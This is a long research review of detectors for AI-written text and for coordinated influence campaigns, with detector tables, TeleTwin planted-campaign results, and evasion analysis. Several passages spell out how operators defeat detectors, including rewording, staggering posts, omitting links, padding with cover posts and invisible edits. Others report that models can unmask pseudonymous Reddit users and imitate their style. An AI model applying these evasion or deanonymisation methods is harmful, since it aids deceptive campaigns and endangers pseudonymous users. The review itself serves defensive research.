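| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | English human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 97.3% | 0.01% |
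| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 0.10% |

The false-positive rates come from 9,687 human texts, of which Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. With so few errors, the exact rates are uncertain. A detector that flagged none of these texts could still wrongly flag about 0.03% of human texts overall.

If these rates held for social media, then in a million posts with only 10,000 from a campaign, Carbon would flag about 9,700 campaign posts and 100 human-written ones, for a precision of 99%. Nearly all the remaining errors would be AI-written posts by honest people. Such posts are much more common in some venues than in others. Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated, but hardly any of the Reddit comments the team collected.

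Two of the study's researchers work for companies whose products it compares, one at Pangram Labs, which also gave the team free credits, and the other at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The general result also has support from the testing company Vals AI, which had reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

Because the collections are public, the models may have seen some of the documents in training. To check, the team ran the detectors on 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Carbon flagged 78% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-written and 0.5% of those it labelled human. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, flagged 95% and 1.8% respectively. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the test measures only agreement with Pangram. Still, it shows that detectors that seem almost interchangeable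 on old benchmarks can disagree on about a fifth of the AI-labelled articles when the text is new.

Detection has improved quickly as models have become more capable. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was correct 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was correct 94% of the time. Across 61 models, the correlation between detection accuracy and a general index of capability was 0.94. This suggests that progress in AI can help detectors as well as those trying to evade them. However, the models were all tested on the same texts, so the results don't show how well capable detectors would identify text from equally capable generators fine-tuned to blend in.

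AI prose was harder to detect when a model had rewritten or polished a person's text. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Carbon recognised it in 81% to 83% of these cases. A campaign may well produce such text if its staff write one message and use a model to vary it. The study does not report detection results by length or test fine-tuned generators, the two conditions that matter most for tweets.

### Naming the model and the person

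Desai and colleagues also tested whether frontier models could identify a text's source. Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time for text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and 35% of the time for text from eight other companies' models. It attributed nearly all the text from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude.

Such a verdict could help an analyst comparing accounts. It would be suspicious if forty supposed strangers all seemed to post text from the same uncommon model, but not if they all seemed to use a popular chatbot. But the test used stories, news articles and opinion pieces, typically about 900 to 2,000 words long, so it is unclear whether the method works on short posts.

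The models could often name human authors. The team used 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised them. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews without a list of candidates. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, and 2% of the time for people who had not posted there.

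The models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. This ability is poorly suited to catching covert campaigns, because their accounts are often new. It poses a much greater risk to long-standing members of a community who rely on a pseudonym. A platform that sent every post to a frontier model to look for bots could also learn who some of those members are. Rewriting the comments with AI gave only partial protection, reducing Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying Reddit commenters from 16.8% to 10.4%.

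A model that knows a person's style may also be able to copy it. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit community, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had already identified from real comments, it named the imitated user as the author of at least one of the two comments. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so human readers might not find them convincing. If they did, a campaign could imitate a trusted community member without any fine-tuning.

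### Short and edited texts

Shill and Nandi tested nine openly available detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on texts of different lengths. They set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of full-length human documents, then cut some of the human and machine documents to 50 words. Three detectors responded in three different ways:

- RADAR, a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphrasing program, went from catching 24% of machine texts to catching 74%. But it also flagged 61% of the human texts.
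- Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of human texts, but its catch rate fell from 72% to 32%.
- Binoculars stayed about the same.

Judged by catch rate alone, RADAR would be the best choice for short posts, but it wrongly flags most of those written by people. The Binoculars result is consistent with Janga and Zhan, who found that it flagged far too many human texts of 10 tokens. Texts of 50 words are several times longer, and false flags may become a problem somewhere between those lengths. The 50-word texts were excerpts from longer documents, and the machine texts came from models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for real posts or current models.

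Shill and Nandi's study mainly aimed to correct a flaw in how researchers test detectors. Researchers often edit the machine texts, to imitate someone evading detection, and compare them with untouched human texts. But people's texts change too, for instance when they pass through grammar checkers or formatting software, so Shill and Nandi made the same edits to both. Editing only the machine texts seemed to raise the detector's AUC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, but no significant gain remained when they edited both. The edits had made all the writing look more machine-like, which looked like better detection when only the machine texts were edited.

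The worst results came from changes that readers cannot see. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of unedited human texts, two simple word-probability detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human documents in one collection. In the study's other collection, a version of Fast-DetectGPT with a better language model flagged more than 99% of altered human documents, while a weaker version flagged only 2%. Cleaning the text first almost completely fixed the problem, so a platform that knows about it can easily avoid it. Changes of wording are harder to counter because no cleaning step can reverse them. One such edit kept the meaning of the machine texts but cut the share that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%.

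### What counts as AI text

All these error rates depend on the assumption that every text has a correct label. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, argue that researchers have used several incompatible definitions of AI text, often without stating them. They set out seven definitions and collected more than 350 texts from 99 people, who wrote most of them with a model. Their software recorded every edit and every request to the model, so they could label the same text under different definitions.

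Suppose the nurse writes three sentences herself and asks a model to add a fourth of about the same length. Some of the possible verdicts are:

| Definition | Verdict on the nurse's post |
|---|---|
| AI wrote at least half of the document | Human |
| AI wrote at least a fifth of the document | AI |
| AI wrote the sentence | Only the fourth sentence is AI |
| The request to the model broke a rule | Depends on whether the platform allows such requests |
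| The wording does not match the writer's earlier texts | Could flag any sentence, including her own |

Flagging a whole post can be correct under one definition of AI-generated text and a false positive under another. Dycke and colleagues found that detectors often perform well only under particular definitions. A published error rate is therefore of little use to a platform whose rules define AI-generated text differently.

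In their comparison of Pangram with frontier models, Desai and colleagues counted a person's text as AI prose if a model had edited it at all. In the most lightly edited version of one collection, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after the editing passes a certain threshold. The team therefore did not score Pangram on the 8,539 AI-edited documents, almost a quarter of the total, because a disagreement might have reflected only the difference in definitions.

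Dycke and colleagues suggest that labelling whole documents is suitable for finding propaganda and bot networks. The method works if the accounts post only machine-generated text, but a strict threshold would also flag people who used a model to correct their grammar.

### How both results can be right

*When Detection Fails* and the study by Desai and colleagues differ in the length and genre of the texts, the generator and the age of the detectors. Length may explain some of the difference in their results, since a tweet has perhaps a twentieth as many words as the average document in the later study. It cannot explain all of it, because GPTZero judged 94.5% of cases correctly on equally informal tweets when they came from standard GPT-4o, and fell to chance only when the generator was fine-tuned.

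Shill and Nandi also found that the choice of generator affected the performance of eight of their nine detectors more than any edit did. Binoculars had an AUC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT, but only 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model, when words were sampled partly at random. The text that was hardest to detect came from older models without chatbot training. Fine-tuning on tweets may have a similar effect, because it replaces the chatbot's style with that of ordinary users.

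It is less clear how much the newer detectors would help. The best classifier in the 2025 study, which reached 71.6% accuracy, was a small model by today's standards. A frontier model might find differences that it missed if the true distance between the fine-tuned model's tweets and human ones is larger than 0.43. If the distance is close to 0.43, no detector can do much better on single tweets.

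Researchers could easily run a first test because the 505,159 generated tweets are available to them. They could give Pangram 4.1, Carbon and Fable 5.2 the fine-tuned models' tweets along with the human tweets. High accuracy would suggest that the 2025 result reflected weak detectors. But current models may have seen these tweets in training, and GPT-4o is an old generator.

A more decisive test would need two teams. The first would fine-tune a current model on posts from one community and keep the model private. The second would run the detectors without seeing any examples of its output. The researchers would have to watch people write the human posts, since nobody can assume that a post from 2026 is human. Both teams would need to agree beforehand on what counts as AI text and make the same ordinary edits to the human and AI posts. They would then report the share of AI posts caught at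 a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, for posts of perhaps 30, 100 and 750 words, with and without fine-tuning.

Neither study tests detectors on long text from a fine-tuned model. Such a test would be especially useful because it would indicate whether a defender could improve detection by joining an account's short posts and scoring them as one document. If detectors missed the long texts too, joining posts would help little, and the defender would have to rely on how the accounts behave.

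## Tests of coordination detectors on campaigns that platforms removed

Many tools for finding covert networks by their behaviour build on the procedure in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). Other researchers have since changed which behaviours the procedure compares and how it compares them, and have tested these variants on accounts that Twitter removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. The best variants find many of those accounts with few false positives. However, the tests rely on Twitter's own decisions about which accounts belonged to a campaign, and the labelled campaigns all date from 2020 or earlier.

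### The standard method

To build a coordination network and find suspicious groups in it, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose a trace that a campaign might leave, such as links, hashtags, reposts, images or posting times.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Connect each account to every trace it left.
4. Give common traces less weight.
5. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
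6. Keep only the ties between the most similar pairs.
7. Extract the clusters of accounts that these ties connect, and read their posts.

Suppose the nurse, the shopkeeper and a real commuter have each posted four links about the driving charge. The nurse and the shopkeeper have three links in common. One of the three is a popular newspaper article, the only link of theirs that the commuter also posted. The usual measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of links two accounts have in common by the square root of the product of their totals. This gives 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 for the nurse and the shopkeeper, and 1/4 = 0.25 for the nurse and the commuter.

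The popular article should hardly count, because so many people posted it. The usual correction multiplies each trace by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of accounts divided by the number that left the trace. If 500 of 1,000 accounts posted the article and only 10 posted each of the other links, the article's weight is ln 2, or 0.69, and every other link's weight is ln 100, or 4.6. The nurse's similarity to the shopkeeper then falls slightly, to 0.67, while the nurse's similarity to the commuter falls below 0.01.

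The sixth step is the least principled. When Pacheco and colleagues compared reposts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, they kept the strongest 0.5% of ties. A percentage cut-off keeps some ties in any data set, even one with no campaign. As a future improvement, they suggested a chance model that repeatedly shuffles which accounts left which traces and counts how often a pair looks as similar as it does in the real data. Silva and colleagues' random draws, described earlier, serve the same purpose.

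Pacheco and colleagues also expected operators to paraphrase their messages with GPT-2, but guessed that the hashtags would stay the same, so they linked accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. In tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections, this method found 1,809 accounts in 617 daily clusters. On the day they examined most closely, the largest cluster had 404 accounts, all using an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever gun violence killed someone. The method correctly found coordination, but the people who signed up for the app may well have been sincere.

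### Adding time

In another test, Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts only by the half-hour slots in which they posted. They found groups that were promoting cryptocurrencies, apparently to sell at a higher price, but many of the other clusters were spam or advertising on unrelated subjects.

A stricter approach requires accounts to do the same thing at about the same time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes one tool that links accounts only if they shared the same web address within a set period. This time limit makes chance matches rarer, but an operator who knows the limit can keep accounts from being linked by spacing their posts further apart, for example by six minutes when the limit is five.

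Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the window with evidence that fades gradually. The strength of the tie between two accounts is:

tie = Σ e^(−β × gap) / (n − 1)

The sum covers every occasion when both accounts took the same action, such as using a particular hashtag. The gap is the time from one account's action to the other's next matching action, n is the number of accounts that ever took that action, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades.

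If β is 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts used a hashtag, two accounts that used it five minutes apart have 0.061 added to their tie, and two that used it an hour apart have 0.0002 added. If 1,001 accounts had used the hashtag, the five-minute gap would add only 0.0006. Repeated matches add up, so two accounts that often use the same hashtags ten minutes apart can end up with a stronger tie than two that matched once in the same second.

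An analyst can choose β without labelled campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues try a range of values for each kind of behaviour and keep the one that divides the network most clearly into clusters. But some value of β will always give the clearest division, whether or not anyone is coordinating.

### Combining traces and comparing text

A detector that only compares links cannot find a campaign that never shares them. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, therefore merge five networks into one that connects two accounts if they repost the same tweets, share the same links, use the same hashtag sequences, quickly repost the same users, or write similar text.

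Iannucci and colleagues point out that merging different types of activity into one network lets an operator hide the real pattern by having every account like or follow at random, which adds meaningless ties. Their own method keeps hashtags, reposts, mentions and links in separate layers and looks for groups of accounts that stay connected across them.

Text is the hardest trace to use. Luceri and colleagues link two accounts if a language model places at least one tweet from each close together in meaning, but two strangers who both think the driving charge is too expensive will also write tweets with similar meanings. A test of wording can be more specific. Ratcliff-Obershelp similarity, an older measure, is based on long runs of characters that two posts share, so it detects copying and light editing but not a full rewrite. Neither measure detects whether a set of accounts all write in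 a similar style.

### The Synthetic Narrative Coordination Score

In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) combined four measurements into a Synthetic Narrative Coordination Score. They applied it in May 2026 to about 350,000 messages and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, mostly about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. One of the channels, rybar, publishes pro-Russian military analysis in Russian and has more than 1.3 million subscribers.

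| Component | How it is measured | Result for rybar |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic homogenisation (H) | Average closeness in meaning between pairs of messages from the same source | 0.46 on Ukraine, the highest of the Telegram channels |
| Burstiness (B) | Unevenness of the gaps between posts, from −1 (clockwork) to +1 (sharp bursts) | Between 0.05 and 0.10, the steadiest channel |
| Rhetorical repetition (R) | Overlap between a source's 100 most common three-word phrases and those of other sources | Almost zero |
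| Lexical diversity (D) | Share of different words in a typical stretch of 500 | High |

They rescale each component so that the lowest source in an event scores 0 and the highest scores 1, and then combine the components with equal weights:

score = 0.25 × H + 0.25 × B + 0.25 × R − 0.25 × D

Rybar had the highest homogenisation score of the Telegram channels, probably because it writes about one subject in a fixed military vocabulary. The Reddit defence community r/CredibleDefense scored even higher, at 0.51, for the same reason. An analyst who looked only at homogenisation would pick out rybar as the most suspicious Telegram channel, but on the combined score it ranked last among them in all six events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single indicator is enough and that the combined score is more robust.

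The first conclusion seems right, but rybar is poor evidence for the second. Its combined score is low largely because it posts in Russian. Russian words take many different endings, which raises the count of different words, and Russian phrases cannot match English ones, which keeps repetition near zero. Translating rybar's posts into English would probably raise its score a good deal without changing how coordinated the channel is. The composite result is therefore also misleading, in the opposite direction from the result it replaced.

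Burstiness is also a doubtful sign of coordination. The forty accounts in the driving-charge example post at even intervals through the night, which would lower their score. r/news had some of the highest burstiness in the data because its members react to breaking news. The channel with the highest score on American diplomacy over Ukraine was wartranslated, which translates reports from the front line, but that ranking is based on only 369 messages across all six channels.

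Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labelled campaigns to test the score on, so they judged it by whether its rankings were stable and made sense. The channel IntelSlava ranked first in four of the six events, which suggests that the score measures some lasting property of the channel, but a house style or a habit of following the news closely could produce the same stability.

### Results on removed Twitter accounts

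Twitter published the tweets of many accounts that it removed for taking part in state-backed operations. To test a detector, researchers also need innocent accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides both for 26 campaigns that Twitter attributed to 16 state actors. For each campaign, the researchers found other accounts that had used one of its hashtags on the same day as a removed account, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. This gave them about 303,000 control accounts.

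Luceri and colleagues had earlier tested detectors on operations from six countries or pairs of countries, using controls built in much the same way. They first tried the standard method with previous researchers' cut-offs, then with cut-offs tuned for the highest AUC. The last column of the table gives the share of removed accounts with any tie in each network, from the worst country to the best.

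| Trace | AUC, earlier cut-offs | AUC, tuned cut-offs | Removed accounts in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web addresses | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44–94% |
| Same reposts | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58–94% |
| Same hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17–82% |
| Fast reposts of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11–71% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32–90% |

With the earlier cut-offs, most traces were only a little better than guessing, partly because researchers without labels had chosen strict cut-offs to protect innocent users. Those cut-offs left most campaign accounts unlinked. The tuned figures are a best case, because a defender facing a new campaign has no labels to tune on. Similar text was close to useless even after tuning. Luceri and colleagues also tried synchronised posting times but dropped them because they did little to identify the removed accounts.

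Luceri and colleagues got much better results from the same networks by looking for accounts that resembled many others, even weakly, instead of accounts that closely resembled just one other account. They scored each account by its eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with ties to many other well-connected accounts. With both approaches tuned for precision, using centrality raised precision by 0.42 on average and left the true-positive rate about the same. In the merged network, which contained 84% to 97% of the removed accounts, centrality alone gave an average AUC of 0.83.

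A classifier trained on each account's position in the merged network had an average precision of 0.96 within individual countries. With all countries combined, precision was 0.95 and the true-positive rate was 70%. These results are impressive, but about 6% of the accounts in the data had been removed by platforms, which is a high base rate. If the results cover every account in the data, a precision of 0.95 implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.2%. Among 100,000 accounts with 100 campaign members, the same rates would flag 70 members and about 220 innocent accounts, for a precision of about 24%.

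The classifier also learned from some members of an operation before looking for the others, an advantage that defenders often lack. This approach suits a platform that has found part of a network and wants to find the rest, but the results are weaker evidence of how well the classifier would detect new operations. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that classifiers trained on similar networks performed worse on campaigns that were not in the training data.

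Iannucci and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing 20 detectors and variants on all 26 campaigns in the Seckin collection. None of the detectors was trained on the labels. The baselines included matching hashtag sequences; reposts within 10, 30 or 60 seconds; Ratcliff-Obershelp similarity; shared actions within five minutes; and two machine-learning models.

Their preferred measure, weighted precision, is the average purity of the clusters that contain campaign accounts, weighted by the number of campaign accounts in each. Suppose a detector returns one cluster of 10 accounts, all from the campaign, and another of 100 accounts, 10 of them from the campaign. Half of the campaign accounts it found are in a cluster that is 100% campaign, and half are in one that is 10% campaign, so weighted precision is 0.55.

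On this measure, the fading-evidence method with four layers did best, with an average rank of 3.12 out of 20. A much simpler method, which links accounts that mention the same user within five minutes, averaged 3.38 and ranked slightly better across all six of the study's measures (4.74 against 5.10). Combining traces therefore improved little on the best single trace, but with combined traces the analyst need not know beforehand which trace a campaign will leave.

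However, weighted precision does not count it as a mistake when a detector leaves campaign accounts unclustered or forms clusters made up entirely of honest users.

A cluster can consist entirely of removed accounts and still miss most of a campaign. For a campaign from Armenia, the four-layer method's best cluster contained 17 of the 31 removed accounts and no others. For one from the United Arab Emirates, the best cluster also contained only removed accounts, but just 3% or so of the 3,658. That cluster is still a useful lead for an investigator, who can look up the accounts' registration details and use them to find related accounts, but it would be a bad basis for estimating the campaign's size.

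The second omission matters more to ordinary users. The method puts every connected account into a cluster, and Iannucci and colleagues used the labels to pick the best cluster. An analyst without labels would have to read through many clusters, most of them probably harmless, to find it.

In one Chinese campaign, the Ratcliff-Obershelp text-similarity method caught 69% of the removed accounts, but only 4% of the accounts it flagged had been removed.

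How researchers implement a trace can matter as much as which trace they choose. Shared reposts contributed more than any other trace to Luceri and colleagues' classifier, but a method based on shared reposts came last in the comparison of 20 detectors. That method used weekly windows and several other filters, and it found nothing in most campaigns.

### Elections without labels

Researchers have also used these methods on recent data in which nobody had identified the campaigns beforehand. The resulting clusters can be informative, but without labels nobody can count the campaigns the methods missed.

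Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, searched 1.35 million videos about the American presidential election that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024. They adapted the standard method to video, adding traces such as near-identical speech, near-identical images and replies to the same users. Two people then inspected the resulting clusters for signs such as shared profile pictures or matching usernames.

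Several traces led to groups that are hard to explain as coincidence:

- Hashtag sequences linked 68 accounts in August whose names all began with the same candidate's name. Their videos had the same watermark, and more than a third had AI-generated voiceovers.
- Shared web domains linked 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that promoted a film about another candidate.
- Identical speech linked 42 accounts in September. They posted motivational messages in what sounded like a candidate's voice, and a comparison with genuine recordings indicated that most of the clips were synthetic.

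Posting times had been of little use on Twitter but were among the more useful traces on TikTok. They connected more of the accounts promoting the film's candidate, including some that never posted the link. They also connected accounts selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise, accounts copying a popular stock-market channel, and accounts asking for donations to families in Gaza. These groups may have been inauthentic, but selling merchandise for both parties does not count as an influence operation.

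Other traces failed to reveal coordination. Linking accounts that replied to the same users produced a cluster of very active partisans who argued with opponents and defended their candidates, and the researchers judged them to be genuine. Linking accounts by their use of TikTok's tools for responding to someone else's video produced no suspicious clusters, and similar comments mostly came from people reacting to the same popular videos.

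The groups the study found were not hiding carefully. Dozens of accounts carried a candidate's name, and the speech test counted only pairs of accounts that had posted identical words in the same second at least twice. An operator who staggered the posts by a few seconds would escape that test. The researchers chose strict rules to avoid accusing innocent people, and they describe their findings as a lower bound.

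The later disappearance of some suspicious accounts gives the detection results some independent support. All 19 accounts in one October cluster were gone from TikTok by the time of the study, as were all the accounts promoting the film. The reasons are unknown, and many other suspicious accounts were still active.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to several platforms at once, using posts from the months before the 2024 American election. According to Antonakaki and Ioannidis, it used about 46,000 items from Facebook, 6 million from X and 4.3 million from Telegram, all from May and June 2024, and linked accounts through shared web addresses and similar text. Both can connect an X account to a Telegram channel, whereas reposts stay within one platform. Like the TikTok study, it shows how an analyst can find suspicious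 groups in a current election, but it cannot give a true-positive rate.

### How far to trust removal labels

A removal label means that Twitter caught an account, and Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter's detection methods are opaque. If Twitter found a campaign partly through shared links, a detector that compares links will do well on that campaign's accounts because it uses the same evidence. Operations that avoided leaving such evidence may never have been labeled, so the tests can't show how well any detector would find them.

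Campaigns that Twitter missed can also lower a good detector's measured precision. Suppose a detector flags 100 removed accounts and 100 control accounts, and those controls all belong to a covert network that nobody has found. The detector's measured precision would be 50%, although every flag was correct. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a cryptocurrency spam ring that ended up among the controls because it used the same hashtag as a state campaign. A test built from TikTok's removals would have the same problem with the accounts that TikTok left online.

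Researchers have the removed accounts' complete histories, often covering several years, but only a small sample of each control account's posts. In Luceri and colleagues' data, the removed Chinese accounts had about 2,700 tweets each and their controls had about 46. An account with thousands of tweets has many more chances to post the same link or hashtag as others, so it may look central simply because the data contain more of its activity. This difference could explain some of the reported success. Seckin and colleagues suggest comparing accounts that were active over similar periods, and rerunning the main tests that way would show how much of the success remains.

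Another limitation is the age of the data. None of the 26 campaigns has data from after 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and their operators had little access to software that could cheaply rewrite a message for every account. Twitter has since closed the interface that researchers used to collect control accounts, and Seckin and colleagues describe collecting new data as prohibitively expensive. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, a 2026 paper by Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, still uses the same collection.

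Their study also analyses tweets about the 2019 British general election, for which no removal labels exist. It classes accounts with the top 1% of similarity scores as "coordinated". Di Marco and colleagues avoid calling these accounts inauthentic, because the data cannot show whether the accounts are genuine. They add that viral trends, memes and popular hashtags can make people behave similarly without deliberate coordination.

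Platforms most want to find campaigns during elections and wars, which also produce many such trends. The 2020 network study tried to account for honest coordination by including members of the American Congress and the British Parliament among its comparison groups. Politicians from one party often openly push the same message on the same day. The study found that legitimate communities like these made its classifiers less accurate.

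## Planted campaigns: which signals survive rewriting by a language model

A planted campaign is a synthetic campaign that researchers insert into real or simulated data. Because they created it, they know every member, so the test does not depend on which accounts Twitter caught. They can also change one tactic at a time, for example by having a model reword every message while the posting times stay the same. However, the campaign uses only the tactics its designers thought of.

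Older campaigns were easier to find partly because their operators worked for pay. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), a study of campaigns that faked grassroots support on several continents, found very similar traces in all of them. Its explanation is that hired operators, unlike real activists, have no personal commitment to the cause, so many put little effort into giving each account its own personality or habits. Closer supervision could fix this but costs money, and a language model removes much of that expense.

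### How the TeleTwin test works

In the TeleTwin study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five coordination detectors on campaigns written by a language model. They used data from Telegram, a messaging app where public channels broadcast to subscribers and can forward each other's messages. Telegram publishes no lists of removed campaigns, so researchers have few ways to get reliable labels other than planting campaigns themselves. The planted campaigns existed only in the researchers' files.

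The real background consisted of 1.07 million messages that 195 channels published between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran. The researchers found most of the channels by starting from six and following forwarded messages, which led them mainly to pro-Russian and "alternative geopolitics" channels. They then searched for channels with other perspectives and added 28. Israeli channels remained scarce because the collection covers only English and Russian, and the large Israeli news channels publish in Hebrew.

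Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day as cover. It also pushed a fictional claim, usually four times a day. Some claims named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor would open. Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download and run, wrote all the posts.

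The 20 campaign configurations differed in these respects:

- Wording: the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, paraphrased it in two languages (half in English, half in Russian), or restated it in their borrowed voices.
- Timing: they posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours.
- Size and links: the number of channels varied, and some campaigns included the same link in every message.
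- Setting: the campaign ran in a calm fortnight in July or during the war between Israel and Iran in June.
- Claim and intensity: the claim was distinctive or vague, and each channel posted it four times a day or once.

The researchers generated each configuration three times, with new text and different cover channels, and averaged the results.

The detectors look for pairs of channels that do the following more than others:

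- Identical text: post the same text within an hour of each other, not counting forwards.
- Shared links: post the same web address within an hour.
- Synchrony: post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- Word overlap: publish posts within six hours that have most of their distinctive words and two-word phrases in common.
- Semantic similarity: publish posts within six hours that are close in meaning, according to a model that places English and Russian text in the same numerical space.

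Large news channels cover the same events, so they publish many similar posts, and in early tests they outranked the campaigns. The researchers therefore divided the number of matches by the channels' output:

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

### What defeats each detector

The table shows each detector's AUC for nine of the configurations, all with ten channels in the calm fortnight. "Staggered" means the channels spread their posts over six hours. Every campaign posted distinctive claims four times a day unless otherwise noted in the first column.

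| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Word overlap | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, synchronised, same link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, synchronised | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, synchronised | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, same link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
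| Two languages, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, staggered, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors works very well until the operator avoids the one signal it measures, and then falls to about chance. Rewording the messages defeats the identical-text detector, leaving out the link defeats the link detector, and spreading the posts over six hours defeats the synchrony detector. Some values are below 0.5, probably because real channels sometimes repeat each other's text or post at the same moment, while the planted ones no longer did.

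Word overlap holds up better, since a paraphrase still tends to contain the name of the invented relief group. But its AUC fell to 0.63 when a paraphrased campaign had only five channels, and to 0.81 during the war, when real channels were publishing far more about the same events. It was also worse at detecting plain paraphrases when the claim was vague. It did better when the channels restated a vague claim in their own voices, with an AUC of 0.92 at four posts a day. One possible reason is that the rewrite failed in 3% to 6% of those posts, so the channel posted the original wording.

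Semantic similarity identified all 18 campaigns that posted four times a day, with an AUC of 1.00 after rounding. For a campaign with n channels, at least 87% of the n top-ranked channels belonged to it. Posting in two languages or giving each channel its own voice did not help the operator. Luceri and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.52 from similar text on removed Twitter accounts. The planted channels repeated one claim several times a day, whereas accounts in a real operation may post about many things.

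*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) also used semantic similarity to find repeated messages in real data. It linked tweets with a similarity of at least 0.9, a stricter cut-off than TeleTwin's 0.85, and found 14,213 such tweets in discussions of alleged fraud in the 2020 American election and 11,905 in discussions of a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Only 16% of the election tweets and 13% of the COVID-19 tweets belonged to groups of at least five. Two or three near-identical tweets could easily come from people quoting the same line, so an analyst would need other evidence before calling them a campaign.

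### One message a day

The semantic detector no longer reliably ranked campaign channels at the top when each posted a vague claim only once a day. Its AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrased messages and 0.87 for messages in the channels' own voices, but its precision among the ten top-ranked channels was only 0.10 and 0.03. An analyst who checked those ten channels would find one campaign member in the first case and usually none in the second. Ten of about 205 channels belonged to the campaign, so picking ten at random would give a precision of about 0.05.

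The AUC stays high because most real channels rank below the planted ones, but some real channels rank at the top of the list because they resemble each other even more than the planted channels do.

The posting rate probably matters so much because of how the score is calculated. Suppose each campaign message matches exactly one message from every other channel in the campaign. With four messages and ten cover posts a day, each tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and five ties give a score of 1.43. With one message and ten cover posts a day, each tie is 1/11, and five ties give a score of about 0.45. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored real channels over one week without any campaign, half scored above 0.14 and a tenth above 0.44. Channels posting four campaign messages a day would therefore stand out clearly, but about a tenth of real channels would score as high as those posting one.

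By the same arithmetic, an operator could keep posting four messages a day and hide them by publishing 40 cover posts instead of 10. Each tie would then be 4/44, or 1/11 again. A model can write cover posts for almost nothing, so the perfect scores in the table may depend heavily on how few the planted channels published. The study did not test this on the real data.

An operator could also use more channels. Forty channels that each post once a day publish as many messages as ten that each post four times a day, but the score counts only a channel's five strongest ties, so the extra channels would hardly raise it. A detector that used all the ties might do better, because weaker similarities are enough to detect a larger group. Running forty channels is harder, though, because each one needs its own audience.

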